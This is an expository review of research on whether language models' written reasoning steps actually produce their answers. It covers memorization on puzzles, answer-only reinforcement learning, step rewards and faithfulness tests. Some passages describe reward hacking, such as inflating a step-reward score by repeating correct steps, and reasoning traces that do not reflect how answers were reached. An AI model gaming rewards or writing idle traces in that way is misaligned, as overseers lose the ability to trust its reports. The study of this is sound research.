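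Xie and colleagues turn this idea into a memorization score:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (solved − still solved after a small change) / total

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. The score is the share of all puzzles that the model solves before the change but not after it. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those after the change, its consistency is 40/90, or about 0.44, and its score is (90 − 40)/100, or 0.5.

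An unreliable model can get a positive score without memorizing anything. If it solves each version of a puzzle independently with probability *p*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Xie and colleagues report scores of around 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people, which is hard to explain without memorization. Llama3-8B's score of about 0.8 when the changed puzzle defined knights as liars is less convincing, because a model that had learned a sound method but ignored the new definition would fail in the same way.

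They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini separately on puzzles of each size, usually 1,000 at a time, using either the answers alone or the answers with generated steps. Including the steps did not consistently make GPT-4o-mini memorize less. But both models got better at new puzzles as they memorized more, and training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes. Of the puzzles Llama3-8B solved, the share it failed after they were changed fell during training, even as the memorization score rose. This can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. If accuracy rises from 30% to 95% while the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.57.

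Models can even learn to solve the puzzles without seeing any steps. After training on just the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Xie and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of Llama3-8B models trained only on answers, and it distinguished true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly. They tested the classifier on the same statements they had fitted it to, which can inflate its accuracy, but it did much worse on the model before fine-tuning. So a model that writes out the steps for one of these puzzles may have another way to reach the answer.

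When fine-tuned on 10,000 puzzles, GPT-4o-mini still generally did better if the training data included reasoning steps. The exception was two-person puzzles, the easiest kind, on which the model trained on eight-person solutions sometimes kept listing assumptions and contradictions without reaching a conclusion.

Xie and colleagues tested what the steps contribute by corrupting them while keeping the answers correct. In one training set, they shuffled the steps of every solution. In another, they replaced one step in every solution with a step from a different puzzle, changing the names to fit. Training on either set still made GPT-4o-mini better at new puzzles. With one wrong step per solution, it learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy than with clean solutions, and shuffling did more harm.

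Improved accuracy after training on worked solutions is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons by the steps, since accuracy also improves when the steps are in an order that makes no sense. But accuracy was lower with shuffled steps than with intact ones, so the steps had some effect. A model trained on shuffled steps presumably writes shuffled steps itself, and these may be less useful for reaching the answer, or even interfere with it. Xie and colleagues scored only the answers, so their results don't show how closely the models' own steps followed the training solutions.

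### Finding examples that teach shortcuts

If some training examples encourage a model to skip the reasoning, developers could try to find them and make them count less in training. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each model parameter changed slightly, to look for such examples. Their method, SART, uses two measurements.

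The first, *A*, compares the gradient of one example with the average gradient on a separate set of problems where the shortcut doesn't work. It is the cosine of the angle between them, so a low or negative value means that learning from the example helps little or even does harm on those problems. The second, *R*, is the share of the example's gradient that comes from its answer tokens:

*R* = Σ(answer tokens) ‖∇ℓₜ‖ / Σ(all tokens) ‖∇ℓₜ‖

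Here ℓₜ is the loss on token *t*, and ‖∇ℓₜ‖ is the size of its gradient. With the settings that Cao and colleagues chose, the two combine as

score = max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5)

and the example gets a weight of *e* to the power −3 × score. An example with *A* = −0.1 and *R* = 0.8 scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so it counts for about 12% of its normal weight.

The method also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. When *A* is below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the average gradient. This makes sense when *A* is negative, because that part does harm, but when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, the removed part helps.

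Cao and colleagues tested SART on three artificial yes/no tasks. In one, the model must say whether *a* + *b* is at least 10, but 70% of the training data follows a shortcut, which is to check only whether *a* is at least 5. After ordinary training, the model was right on 77.6% of the test questions where the shortcut works and 3.2% of those where it fails. With SART, it scored 98.0% and 95.8%.

These improvements are large, but they provide little evidence about worked solutions. The model had only 3.2 million parameters, and the tasks involve nothing like the long traces that reasoning models write. SART was also slightly worse at identifying shortcut examples than a simple filter that removes examples the model is very confident about, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.64 compared with 0.69. Some of SART's advantage may come from the 500 problems it uses as a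 guide, all of which follow the true rule. Using it on real solutions would take a similar set, and building one requires knowing what the shortcuts are.

In a worked solution, a high *R* could also mean that the model already predicts the steps well but still predicts the answer poorly. *R* would then show where the model has most left to learn, but not whether it uses the steps to get the answer.

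### How fine-tuning affects reasoning the model already had

Many fine-tuning datasets contain no worked steps. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately on medical exam questions, commonsense reading questions, and GSM8K, the only one of the three datasets whose training data included steps. They then asked the fine-tuned models to reason step by step on test questions from all three datasets and a second medical dataset, and compared their final answers with those of the original models.

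All three models did worse on GSM8K after fine-tuning. On the other tests, accuracy fell in many cases but not all, and usually fell more for Llama than for GPT-4. In one of Llama's medical answers after fine-tuning, the steps just repeat that the patient's blurry vision and pain are serious and need immediate attention. The original model's answer was not much better, since it described a photograph it had not been given, concluded that the patient had herpes simplex keratitis, and then chose the option for herpes zoster keratitis.

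To test faithfulness, Lobo and colleagues cut each trace after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and asked the model for an answer. If the answer is the same as with the full trace, the missing steps probably had little influence. Fine-tuning hardly changed the results for the GPT models, but Llama kept its answer more often after training on the commonsense or medical questions, which suggests that its answers depended less on the steps. Some of this increase may reflect worse traces, because cutting off a trace that repeats itself removes nothing useful.

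Most of the decline in faithfulness came from training on bare answers, where the loss does not include reasoning steps, so the decline is poor evidence about training on worked solutions. Llama's traces were more faithful after training on GSM8K, which includes worked solutions, than after training on the commonsense or medical questions. But GSM8K also differs from those sets in subject and difficulty, so the worked solutions may not be the reason.

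In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) studied what happens when a model is trained on worked solutions and then goes through unrelated training. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which could already solve about 95% of the test problems, on its own correct solutions to other competition problems. One version trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each, so the total amount of training was the same. A third trained on the same 579 problems as the first, but with a new solution each time.

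The table shows accuracy on 221 competition problems, before and after three kinds of further training. The last two were stress tests with 20 updates at three times the learning rate.

| Solutions in training | Before | After one pass of everyday instructions | After stress test on instructions | After stress test on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
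| 4,480, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| New solutions to the same 579 problems | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The three versions were almost equally accurate at first, so a test at that point would not have shown that one was fragile. The third version was undamaged, so the harm came from repeating the same texts, not from having few problems. Sheikh found the same pattern in two more runs with new problems, although the drop under the instruction stress test varied almost fivefold.

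The repeated version kept its ability to reason. After the instruction stress test, five updates on new worked solutions closed 98% of the gap with the version that had seen each solution once. Twenty updates on examples of the reasoning format, which contained almost no mathematics, did equally well. The later training had apparently made the model less likely to reason properly, or for long enough. After the stress test on bare answers, the repeated version's median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the version that saw each solution once.

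Sheikh began every response scored in the table with the marker that opens a block of reasoning. Without the marker, none of the models checked after the instruction stress test still reasoned before answering, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The version trained once on each solution solved 94.7% with the marker. This is strong evidence that a model can depend heavily on writing out its reasoning for problems of this difficulty, though it doesn't show that any particular step matters.

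Qwen could already solve the competition problems, so the training did not have to teach it a new procedure. Sheikh also trained it to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which the untrained model did correctly only 0.2% of the time. The version trained on each solution once got 66.3% right, and the version trained on repeated solutions got 37.9%. Repetition therefore made the new procedure harder to learn, even though both versions had the same number of updates. All of these experiments trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

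### Does a procedure carry over better from a prompt or from training?

A model that has learned a procedure should be able to use it on unfamiliar problems, so it is useful to know whether prompting or fine-tuning generalizes better. Two recent studies gave a model the same data both in a prompt and through fine-tuning. Both studies call learning from the prompt "in-context learning", which includes few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains only a few examples.

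In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts that it could not have seen before. In one test, the data gave fictional celebrities' names followed by descriptions, and the model had to pick the right name for a description. It was almost always right when the data was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after being fine-tuned on the data. In-context learning also worked better than fine-tuning for drawing a conclusion from two statements. Its advantage was smaller on a larger set of connected facts, and fine-tuning did better on some of those tests with a smaller version of the model.

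Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reached a different result with 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters. They made up languages in which a grammar determines which strings of symbols are valid, then tested whether a model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings made invalid by a single change. On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning for most models, and every model was almost perfect after enough examples. When they changed some of the grammar's rules, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

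The results may differ because Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could draw a new conclusion from facts, while Ghosh and colleagues tested whether it could recognize a pattern. Neither result shows which method makes a model follow taught steps more closely. A string in an artificial language is either valid or invalid, with no reasoning to grade, and the tests on facts only required the model to give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

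Lampinen and colleagues included one preliminary experiment on learning a procedure. They invented an operation that resembles taking a derivative but has its own rules. For example, an exponential such as 64ˣ becomes *x*⁶⁴, and a product *u* × *v* becomes *v* × *u* plus the product of the two transformed parts. The model saw examples of the operation and had to apply it to new expressions. In-context learning did better when there were few examples, and fine-tuning improved as the number grew. The researchers scored how much the output text overlapped with the correct result, so a model that only swapped *u* and *v* would still get partial credit. They did not ask for intermediate steps in this comparison.

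They then added a short step to the fine-tuning data that named the types of function in the expression. With eight training examples, the model did better when this step came before the answer, but it did not get the same benefit when the step came after. This suggests the step helped because the model wrote it before answering, not just because it was in the training data. However, there were few training runs, and a version in which a language model wrote the extra steps did not show this improvement.

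*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained on problems in one form could use the same procedure on problems in another. The task was to find the shortest time needed to finish a job when some parts can happen at once. If boiling potatoes takes 20 minutes, chopping onions takes 5, and frying both together takes another 10, the answer is 30 minutes. The researchers wrote equivalent problems in ordinary language, as graphs and as computer code, then trained each model on one form and tested it on all three.

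The models usually did well on the form they had trained on, but training on graphs or code did not reliably help with problems in words. This was true even when the training data included a stronger model's full solutions, though Lin and colleagues had selected these solutions by checking only the final answer. They conclude that models often learn surface patterns specific to one form of the task. But a problem in words also requires the model to work out how the parts of the job depend on each other, which a graph shows directly. A model that can find the longest chain of dependent parts could still fail because it misread the description.

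One of their own results supports this possibility. They trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on final answers. It solved 78.2% of new problems in words after training on graphs and then on problems in words, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on problems in words alone. With supervised fine-tuning on bare answers, training on graphs first made almost no difference (24.9% against 24.4%).

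## What happens to the steps when training rewards only the final answer?

Reinforcement learning on final answers has become a standard part of training reasoning models since DeepSeek used it for R1 in 2025. It requires an answer key but no worked solutions. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can verify the answer. The program doesn't check the steps, so the reward favors good steps only to the extent that they lead to right answers more often.

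### One problem, six solutions

DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), and many later studies use it too. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. A program gives solution *i* a reward *R*ᵢ of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how well the solution did compared with the rest of its group:

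*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, it adjusts the weights to make solutions with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage.

Suppose a model writes six solutions to the baker's problem, in which 4 trays hold 6 rolls each and the baker sells 9:

| Solution | Steps | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
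|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15 | 15 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 trays hold 18, 18 − 3 = 15 | 15 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 25, 25 − 9 = 15 | 15 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 16 | 16 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 9 = 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | 0 | −1 |

Half the answers are right, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Solution 3 gets both calculations wrong, but it has the same advantage as the two sound solutions. The multiplication in Solution 4 is correct, but it gets the same −1 as the faulty subtraction after it.

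If all six answers had been right, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) notes that, in a similar method, such a group contributes nothing to training. A model that always answers a problem correctly therefore gets no correction for flawed steps on that problem.

### Why answer rewards might still favor sound steps

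Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers improves the steps as well. Let *p* be the share of the model's solutions to a problem that have sound steps. Let α be the probability that a sound solution ends in the right answer, β the same probability for a flawed solution, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

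sound solutions: (1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ

flawed solutions: −*p*(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so updates make sound solutions more probable on average.

Of the six solutions, 1 and 2 are sound and have right answers, so *p* is 1/3 and α is 1. One of the four flawed solutions has the right answer, so β is 1/4. The formulas then give an average advantage of +1 for the sound solutions and −0.5 for the flawed ones. Solution 3 is flawed but still gets +1 because its answer is right. The average for flawed solutions is negative only because the other three have wrong answers.

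Suppose training multiplies the probability of every solution with a right answer by the same factor until wrong answers disappear. Sound solutions grow from 1/3 of the total to 2/3, as Wen and colleagues predict, but solutions like number 3 also grow, from 1/6 to 1/3. The trace error rate therefore stays at 1/3. β rises from 1/4 to 1 because the only flawed solutions left have right answers, whereas Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training.

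Real training can do better than this because the model uses the same weights on every problem. Striking out the sixes earns a reward on 16/64 but not on 26/64, while dividing the top and bottom by a common factor earns a reward on both. Training should therefore discourage a faulty method if it gives wrong answers on some of the training problems, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the steps that never changes the answer.

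The argument also depends on good steps leading to right answers more often than bad steps do. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a poor base model may not turn correct intermediate steps into right answers often enough. Suppose a model can set up the right equation but solves it only one time in ten, while its guesses are right one time in five. Training that rewards only the final answer would then favor guessing.

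Pass@K counts a problem as solved if any of *K* attempts has the right answer. Models rewarded only for right answers beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models catch up when given enough attempts. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base models' successes come from flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A model that does this in 1% of its attempts will almost certainly do it at least once in 1,024.

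Researchers proposed CoT-Pass@K, a measure that requires at least one of K attempts to have both a right answer and a sound reasoning trace. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained by rewarding only final answers, beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the traces, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. If the judge sometimes passed flawed solutions, that would mostly help the model that writes more of them, probably the base model, so such errors are unlikely to explain the result. But a bias toward long, explicit solutions could have favored the trained model.

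This is good evidence that training on answers can produce more sound solutions, but CoT-Pass@K can rise while the trace error rate stays the same. In the six-solution example, the share of solutions that are right and sound doubles, and so does the share that are right but flawed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches the more modest conclusion that this kind of training changes which outputs the model favors but doesn't reshape how the model represents arithmetic errors internally.

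### Flaws that remain after training

Computer code allows an exact check of the steps, because running a program reveals every intermediate value. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, had GPT-4o insert print statements into short Python programs to serve as checkpoints. A model then had to predict what each checkpoint would print and what the program would return, and a Python interpreter supplied the correct values. An invented example shows how a model can fail a checkpoint and still get the answer right:

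```
def f(word):
    big = word.upper()
    print(big)
    return len(big)
```

For the input "ab", the program prints "AB" and returns 2. A model that predicts "Ab" at the checkpoint can still answer 2.

The table shows results on the CRUXEval test for models with 7 billion parameters. The last column is a minimum calculated from the other two, in the same way as for Liu and colleagues' process scores. It equals 1 − *S*/*A*, where *A* is the share of right answers and *S* is the share of right checkpoints. This assumes that solutions with right and wrong answers have about the same number of checkpoints.

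| Model | Right answers | Right checkpoints | Wrong checkpoints behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, the starting model | 75.2% | 51.2% | at least 32% |
| CodeReasoner | 85.6% | 63.5% | at least 26% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then answer rewards | 84.5% | 66.3% | at least 22% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 91.6% | 80.7% | at least 12% |

CodeReasoner, an earlier model, was trained on final outputs and probably never on predicting checkpoints, which may have lowered its score. The third model is a fairer comparison, because its fine-tuning included the checkpoints and only its reinforcement learning left them out. Rewarding each checkpoint as well as the final answer raised step accuracy by 14.4 points over that model. The gain in answer accuracy is less certain, because elsewhere the paper reports 88.0% for what appears to be the same model and test.

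Both models trained on answers got more checkpoints right than the starting model did, so their training did not make the steps worse overall. It isn't clear that the answer rewards caused the improvement, since both models also had supervised fine-tuning and there is no step score for that stage alone. In Wang, Li and colleagues' own figures, at least 12% of the checkpoints behind StepCodeReasoner's right answers were still wrong, which contradicts their claim that rewarding each step effectively rules out reaching a correct answer by flawed reasoning.

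Flaws can also enter through the training data. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one continuation to another and is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. They explored many possible searches for each question and chose the preferred and rejected steps from the results. When they chose by the final answer alone, 19.8% of the preferred examples came from solutions with a right answer but a flawed step. When a process reward model also scored the steps, the share fell to 10.7%.

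The difference carried over to the trained models. On 1,500 questions, the version trained on answers alone got 447 right, but 40.3% of those answers had a flawed intermediate step. The version trained with step scores got 474 right, 26.8% of them with a flawed step. Search-R1, a separate system that did use reinforcement learning on final answers, got 439 right, 33.3% of them with a flawed step.

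A language model, QwQ-32B, graded these steps without information about which system had written them. It had also labeled the data used to train the process reward model, so the better result may partly reflect a model learning to write steps that QwQ-32B rates highly. When Claude Opus 4.7 regraded a sample, the two graders agreed on 80.6% of steps, but their agreement on the 50 pure reasoning steps was little better than chance (a kappa of 0.12). Under the strict rubric, a step was bad by default and a search could fail just for returning irrelevant documents, so 40.3% is not comparable with the 16% trace error rate in the physics solutions.

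In some cases, the net gain from rewarding only final answers seems to consist entirely of right answers that the written reasoning does not support. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that, on five collections of questions about images, this training raised accuracy, but the share of answers that were both right and consistent with their reasoning stayed at 47.4%.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that traces can also become vague. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks, removed any statement of the answer from each trace, and asked GPT-4o-mini to infer the answer from what remained. A trace counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer with and without seeing the question. The share of sufficient traces fell on 17 tasks. On one of these, which involved rearranging a matrix,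 accuracy rose while the traces turned into general plans with no intermediate results.

A second measure, how much the answer depended on the trace, fell on 19 tasks. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, so the reward did little to favor useful steps. A little supervised fine-tuning on good traces before the reinforcement learning largely prevented the problem.

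### How easy the answer is to guess

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found almost no solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But when models had to choose the better of two responses to a user and write a critique explaining why, the critique was flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

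They attribute the contrast to the size of the answer space, meaning the number of answers a model could plausibly give. Suppose that half of a model's solutions are sound and always right, and the other half guess evenly among *m* answers. The trace error rate is then

(1/2)(1/*m*) / (1/2 + (1/2)(1/*m*)) = 1/(*m* + 1)

That is 33% for two options, 20% for four and about 0.1% for a thousand. Wen and colleagues' gap, α − β, widens from 0.5 to 0.999, so rewarding the answer separates sound from flawed solutions much better when answers are hard to guess.

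The preference results allow a rough test of this explanation. If a model either identifies the better response or guesses at random between the two, its lucky guesses are as common as its wrong answers. At an accuracy of *A*, lucky guesses should therefore make up (1 − *A*)/*A* of its right answers.

| Model | Right choices | Flawed critiques expected from guessing | Flawed critiques found |
|---|---|---|---|
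| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 22% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 24% | 33.6% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 65.0% | 54% | 44.2% |

Guessing alone gives figures of about the right size, though the fit is loose. The grading may explain part of the contrast with mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both tasks, but for the preference task it measured how closely the model's critique matched a human's, so a valid critique that raised a different point could count as flawed. In mathematics, it compared solutions with a reference. Automatic graders tend to miss flaws behind right answers, so the true rate of such flaws on MATH-500 may be higher than reported.

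The size of the answer space probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies, but not all of it. GSM8K answers are integers and hard to guess, and the outputs of Python programs often are too. Yet human annotators found errors in the steps behind about a fifth of the right GSM8K answers from one of Uesato and colleagues' answer-trained models. When a hard-to-guess answer is right despite faulty steps, the model has usually made a mistake that cancels out or doesn't affect the answer, and a larger answer space doesn't prevent such mistakes.

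Multiple-choice questions are a risk in training because a model can choose the correct option despite faulty reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that was asked about two pairs of magnets. The model said that the first pair attract each other, though the picture shows two south poles facing each other, and still chose the correct option. A reward for the answer would have reinforced the faulty reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that developers often remove multiple-choice questions from mathematical training data or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Preference judgments, however, unavoidably have two options.

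### What happens on proofs

A proof problem often states the result in advance, so a model can earn credit only for the argument. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) describes how reasoning models went from struggling with olympiad proofs to solving most of the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The leading systems reportedly solved five of the six.

The best models have since improved further. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the 2026 olympiad, whose problems came out after the models' training data ended. A complete proof earned 7 points, and one that left any essential step unproved earned 0. Each proof was audited by a model other than the one that wrote it, and three past medalists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The weaker models attempted the contest 18 times and never solved Problem 3.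 GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points out of 42 with its developer's own software and 32.0 with AutoFyn, a system that organizes a model's work on long tasks.

Not all reasoning models do poorly on proofs anymore, therefore. This doesn't show that rewarding final answers was enough to fix the problem, because developers may also have rewarded proofs or individual steps.

Rewarding proofs requires a grader, since there is no answer key to match. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models had a correlation with human experts' average scores of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends human checks on individual proofs. Reinforcement learning uses the grade for each proof, and many of those grades can be wrong even when the averages agree closely.

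### What step rewards cost

Rewarding the steps can damage the reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with different rewards. One of these, the step reward, was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions but assessed the reasoning traces on only 45.

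| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces | Average difference from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.00 steps |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.64 steps |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.49 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.49 steps |

The model rewarded only for steps gave the most right answers but had the fewest valid traces. GPT-4o sorted the errors and often found contradictions in the traces. The reward checks each calculation separately, so a trace can consist of correct calculations that don't fit together. According to the paper's abstract, step rewards produced more valid traces and brought their lengths closer to the reference, but the paper's results show the opposite.

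With 45 questions, 22% is 10 valid traces and 40% is 18, a difference that could be chance. The gap between 10 and the mixed reward's 27 is much harder to attribute to chance. But Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once, so the order might be different in another run. Training with a reward weighted 10% on steps and 90% on the answer produced 49.3% correct answers, fewer than the answer reward alone. They suggest that conflicting signals caused this.

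A model can also learn to exploit the step reward. Suppose the reference has four steps, and a model writes three correct steps and one wrong one, for a score of 3/4. If the grader credits repeated steps, copying two of the correct ones raises the score to 5/6 without improving the solution. Palandye and colleagues penalize traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference, but this six-step trace is exactly 1.5 times as long, so the penalty doesn't apply. Wang, Wang and colleagues considered rewarding critiques for the share of a human critic's points they covered, but found that this also tends to encourage reward hacking. They chose a score that also penalizes extra points.

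Another danger is that a model earns credit for plausible steps that lead to a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues give the step reward only when the answer is right, and accuracy fell when they removed this condition. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead subtracts the average step score of all wrong solutions from the score of each one. A wrong solution can then rank above other wrong ones, but wrong solutions as a group gain nothing from fluent steps.

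Step rewards also take more computing. Wang, Wang and colleagues' method made each training step take 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model's average accuracy on seven preference tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The critiques also became more specific, whereas the model trained on answers alone relied more on general praise such as "clear" and "comprehensive".

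Another way to set rewards is to compare only the solutions with right answers. *Prioritizing the Best* ranks these solutions for each question by the quality of their reasoning, so in the baker's problem, solution 3 would earn less than solutions 1 and 2. Ranking raised the share of answers that were both right and consistent with their reasoning from 47.4% to 54.7%, while scoring each solution separately raised it to 52.3%.

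## How can one tell whether the written steps produced the answer?

A model writes its trace before its final answer, but that order doesn't show that the trace produced the answer. The model may have reached the answer another way, as with the 15 in the baker's problem. A trace is idle if the model doesn't use its written steps to get the answer, even if those steps are sound.

Researchers test whether the written steps produced the answer by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes, or by examining the model's internal activity. Grading the steps for validity can't show this.

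Occasionally the text shows that the model didn't use a step it wrote. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how a model may wrongly calculate the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and get the right perimeter. The written 16 can't have produced that answer. If every written step is correct, the text contains no such contradiction, even when the model didn't use some of the steps.

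### Cutting the trace short

The simplest test is to stop the trace early and ask the model for its answer. Lobo and colleagues did this with fine-tuned models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did it with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces per question, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, and recorded whether the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full trace.

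The two curves below are invented. For each task, a model answered 100 five-option questions correctly after a full four-step trace. The table gives the share of those questions it still answers correctly when given only part of the trace.

| Steps kept | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 92% |
| 1 | 25% | 94% |
| 2 | 45% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Lanham and colleagues summarize a curve like this by the area above it. With straight lines between the points, the area for task A is

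(0.80/2 + 0.75 + 0.55 + 0.05 + 0/2) / 4 = 0.44

and the same sum for task B gives 0.04. A small area suggests that the model bypassed its steps. On task A, the model is only guessing until it has some of the trace. On task B, it hardly needs the trace at all.

Even the curve for task A doesn't show that every step mattered. If step 3 states the answer, the model may read it there, and it might have been able to write step 3 without steps 1 and 2. The curve for task B shows that the model can answer without its steps, but not that it ignored them when it had them. Barez and colleagues point out that a model often has several internal routes to the same result. Asked for √144, it might remember that 12 × 12 is 144, calculate the root, and match the question to similar ones, all at the same time. If a researcher blocks one route, another can still produce the answer.

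The next table gives some of Lanham and colleagues' real results. The second column of areas comes from a test in which they planted an error in the trace.

| Questions | Area, trace cut short | Area, error planted | Right without a trace | Right with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
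| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the science questions. But the low figure for ARC Easy follows almost entirely from the model's accuracy. A model that is right on 96% of questions both with and without a trace must give the same answer to at least 92% of them, however it reaches those answers. On LogiQA, the trace changed many answers but didn't raise accuracy much, so answers can depend on the steps even when the steps don't improve them.

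Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined the quickest version of the test, which compares a model's answer after a full trace with its answer with no trace. They ran it on three families of open models and found that weak models often gave the same answer both times only because they favored a particular letter. To correct for this, they divided the rate at which the two answers matched by the rate at which the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. Both rates are 1 for a model that always answers A, so it scores 1.

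After the correction, the smaller models looked much less unfaithful, but a linear fit on accuracy now explained 74% of the variation in the measure, up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure captures faithfulness at all. Part of the link with accuracy comes from the correction itself. A model that always finds the right one of four options will pick the same letter after a random shuffle only a quarter of the time, so its uncorrected score of 1 becomes 1/0.25 = 4. Their doubt still seems justified, because an answer can stay the same when the question is easy or the model favors one letter, as well as when the written steps had no effect.

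### Planting an error

If a model uses its written steps to reach its answer, a mistake in one of them should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues had a language model rewrite one sentence of the written reasoning so that it contained a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. An unchanged answer suggests that the model was not relying on that sentence.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplies the two and gets 7.2%. The planted mistake changes 24% to 20%. The model then calculates 6%, which is not among the options, and chooses 4.67%. Its answer changed, so it was evidently following the written steps.

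Lanham and colleagues present this as a case of choosing the option closest to the calculated result of 6%, but 7.2% is slightly closer than 4.67%. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have returned to the right answer, and the test would have counted the planted step as ignored even though the model had followed it. Multiple-choice questions can therefore make the written steps seem unused when the model did use them.

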